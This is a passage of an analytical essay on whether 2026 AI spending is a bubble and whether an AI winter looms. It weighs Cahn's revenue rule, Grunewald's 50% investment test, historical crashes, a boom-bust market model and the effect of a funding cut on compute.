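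### Whether the spending can pay off

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argues that AI companies sell their services below cost, and that demand would shrink if customers had to pay the full price. Gary Marcus has long expected a price war, because several companies can build similar language models and none can charge much more than the others. OpenAI's flat revenue fits both arguments. It came after a muted response to a new model, so better technology doesn't automatically bring in more money.

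David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, thinks the technology has become stronger but that companies spent too much on it. In 2024 he proposed a rough way to calculate the revenue that AI needs. Double Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales to include buildings and power, then double the result so that the companies using the chips can earn a 50% gross margin. At Nvidia's rate of sales in early 2026, this gives

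$75.2 billion × 4 quarters × 2 × 2 = about $1.2 trillion a year.

OpenAI's revenue is about 4% of that. The rule exaggerates the problem while sales are growing fast, because it requires one year's revenue to cover chips that will work for several years. Spread over five years, the $1.2 trillion becomes $240 billion a year. But companies buy new chips every year, so if their annual purchases stayed level, the yearly bill would climb back to $1.2 trillion within five years.

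Cahn's position fits the events of 2026 better than Zitron's or Marcus's. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, so it is hard to argue that the money bought nothing, but the spending could still prove a bad investment.

### Bubbles in parts of the industry

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, May 2026) defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future income can't justify. The observed price is P = F + B, where F is the value of that income and B is the bubble. People pay for B only because they expect to resell the asset for more.

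That expectation can be rational for a while. If investors require a return of 10% a year, a bubble worth $100 today has to be worth $110 on average next year. If there is a 20% chance that it bursts and becomes worthless, it has to reach $110 / 0.8 = $137.50 if it survives. So a bubble that people know to be risky has to grow faster, which is why economists look for explosive price rises.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe F. For a company whose income grows forever at a steady rate g, a standard formula is

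F = next year's income / (r − g).

With an income of $10 billion, a required return of 10% and growth of 7%, the company is worth $333 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.3%, it is worth $175 billion, a drop of about 47.5%. A fall as large as Nvidia's can therefore happen when investors modestly change their expectations about the distant future, with or without a bubble.

Wang and Chen propose combining several kinds of evidence, including company valuations, price patterns, investor sentiment and how long spending takes to pay for itself. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They see the clearest signs of bubbles in private laboratories with very high valuations, companies that build thin products on top of other people's models, and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the largest public suppliers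 of AI equipment sounder because those companies already have high revenue and profits.

So far the market has moved in almost the opposite direction. Nvidia, the leading supplier, lost nearly half its value in under seven weeks from 6 October, while Anthropic, which was still a private laboratory in May, has risen above its listing price. This doesn't refute Wang and Chen, since Nvidia's scandal had nothing to do with the value of AI. But a supplier's high profits last only if its customers keep spending. If laboratories and data-centre developers have been paying too much, some of Nvidia's revenue comes from the bubble too.

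### Grunewald's test for a winter

Erich Grunewald proposed that an AI winter requires yearly global investment in AI to fall by at least 50%. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, published in March 2023, he gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030 (Grunewald, 2023). He was answering William Eden, who had argued that AI systems were too unreliable, wouldn't get much better and wouldn't make much money.

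Grunewald thought earlier winters had happened mainly because AI failed to produce good results, whereas AI systems in 2023 were already impressive and widely used. He also thought people judged reliability unfairly, because they focused on the hardest things AI could do and forgot the tasks it had mastered. In an earlier test, GPT-3 had failed to sort any of 50 lists of ten numbers, even when given examples of the task. Two years later, Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of the same kind, and it sorted all of them correctly.

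He expected chips to keep improving and the cost of running a model to fall so far that generative AI would be profitable within a year or two. He thought the most likely causes of a winter were that scaling would stop working, models would keep failing on unfamiliar problems, or good training data would run out. Progress since then has mostly supported him on the technology. Demand has also grown. At the time, OpenAI hoped for $1 billion of revenue in 2024, and its annualised revenue is now about 50 times that. His prediction about profits has held up least well.

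By Grunewald's test, late 2026 is not an AI winter. Share prices have fallen, but investment apparently hasn't, and Nvidia has raised its 2027 revenue forecast. A full answer requires spending figures for all of 2027, because companies that decide to cut back may still have to pay for buildings and chips they have already ordered.

Even a 50% fall in spending might not indicate an AI winter. Half of Goldman's $765 billion is about $383 billion, almost exactly what the five largest US technology companies spent on capital expenditure in 2025. Spending could therefore halve and still be at a level that people in 2025 considered a huge boom. Grunewald notes that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, just short of the 50% test, but almost nobody remembers that fall as a winter.

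One commenter on his post similarly objected that the dot-com crash would probably have met the test even though internet use kept growing. The commenter put the chance of a 50% fall above 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, with steady investment, widespread use and fewer advances. Grunewald accepted that his definition was permissive and that investment could halve without "a real winter worthy of the name".

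Given the spending in 2026, 5% looks too low for the event that Grunewald defined. An industry that roughly doubles its spending in a year can undo that growth just as quickly, particularly if it relies on debt. A winter in the ordinary sense, with many years of low funding and little interest in AI, still seems much less likely, because people now use AI at work and some would keep paying for it.

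### Railways and dot-com companies

British railway shares fell by about 60% between 1845 and 1850, but the railways still transformed the country. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but search engines, online shops and cloud computing later became central to the economy. Many early investors had paid too much. The Nasdaq's fall of 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 was much smaller, though the dot-com crash took two and a half years to reach its bottom.

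These comparisons are reassuring about the technology but not about investors' money. Like the comparison with electricity, they are also biased towards technologies that succeeded. AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner. Victorian railway lines still carry trains, and fibre-optic cable from the dot-com boom was useful for many years, but a data centre's chips may be out of date within five years. After a crash, AI companies would keep the buildings, the power connections, the trained models and what their researchers had learned, but they would soon need new chips.

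A fall in share prices can also leave a company's research money intact. When Anthropic's shares dropped below $83, the company kept the $81.3 billion it had raised, because the losses fell on the buyers. A lower price matters the next time a company needs money. At 24 November's low of $75.61, Anthropic would have had to sell about 10% more shares than at $83 to raise the same amount. Large technology companies are even less exposed, since they can pay for research with profits from other businesses, but their shareholders may push them to stop.

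### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti try to show how overinvestment could produce a crash in *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026). Their market model has three quantities, supply x, demand y and investment z, which change according to

- supply: dx/dt = b × z − d × x
- demand: dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u) − α × x × y
- investment: dz/dt = α × x × y − c × z.

Investment creates supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand falls when people buy what they want and recovers towards a ceiling u, as hunger returns after a meal. Sales attract investment, which fades at rate c.

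A boom begins when demand is high and supply is low. Sales rise and attract investment, but the new supply takes time to arrive. By the time it does, less demand is unmet, so sales and investment fall. The extra supply slowly wears out, demand recovers, and the cycle can begin again.

Whether this happens depends on the constants. If all of them except b are 1, the equations have three possible outcomes. When b is below 1, each unit of investment creates too little supply to sustain the market, so the market dies out. When b is between 1 and about 5.4, the market settles down, perhaps after a few swings. When b is above that range, booms and busts repeat indefinitely.

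Roman and Bertolotti combine this with a network in which progress in one technology raises the ceiling for related ones, as the transistor did for much of the computer industry. When investment is very high or the links between technologies are very strong, the swings become chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course later. Such a model can show that a crash is possible but can't predict when it would happen.

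The model also leaves out much of what worries investors in 2026. Its investment responds to current sales, whereas AI companies are building for customers they hope to have in several years. It has no share prices, and it has no debt, so nobody goes bankrupt. The market equations don't distinguish between money for research and money for production. In the network part, a technology's ceiling can rise but never fall, and every technology has the same growth rate.

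The model reproduces a boom and bust in sales of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that many people bought to resell. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also buy AI to use it. The model is most useful as a reminder that a market can crash just because supply arrives late, even if no one breaks a promise.

### What a funding cut would do to progress

A cut in spending slows AI by limiting the supply of compute, but less abruptly than one might expect. Suppose an industry has doubled its spending on chips every year, then cuts it by half and keeps it there. Chips last five years, and a dollar buys 39% more compute each year, which matches Grunewald's figure that value for money doubles about every 2.1 years.

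| Year | Spending on chips | Compute bought | Total compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| First year, if there were no cut | 200 | 2.78 | 4.32 |
| First year of the cut | 50 | 0.70 | 2.23 |
| Second year of the cut | 50 | 0.97 | 3.15 |

Grunewald's threshold has been met, yet total compute grows by 44% in the first year and 41% in the second, because most of the chips are new and so few are retired. If nobody bought another chip, 88% of the compute would still be in use after three years, but none would be after five.

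The effect on models also depends on how fast methods improve. If better methods triple each year what a given amount of compute can achieve, a rate within the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, then effective compute grows 8.3-fold a year without the cut and 4.3-fold with it. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which error is proportional to compute^−0.05, error then falls by about 7% a year instead of 10%. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If the shortage reduced the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to twofold, error would fall by only about 5% a year, roughly half the rate without the cut.

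Research could suffer much more if companies put paying customers first. Suppose that customers and research each started with half of the 1.55 units of compute. If customers double their use in the first year of the cut, they need 1.55 of the 2.23 units available. That leaves 0.68 for research, 12% less than before, even though the industry has 44% more compute. A laboratory with fast-growing sales and little new money could have to choose between customers and research well before its total compute shrank.

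Companies may also slow down for reasons other than a shortage of money. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a safety measure, and the company announced it less than two weeks after raising more than $100 billion. If new models arrive more slowly in 2027, people will need to check what the laboratories spent before they blame a lack of funds.
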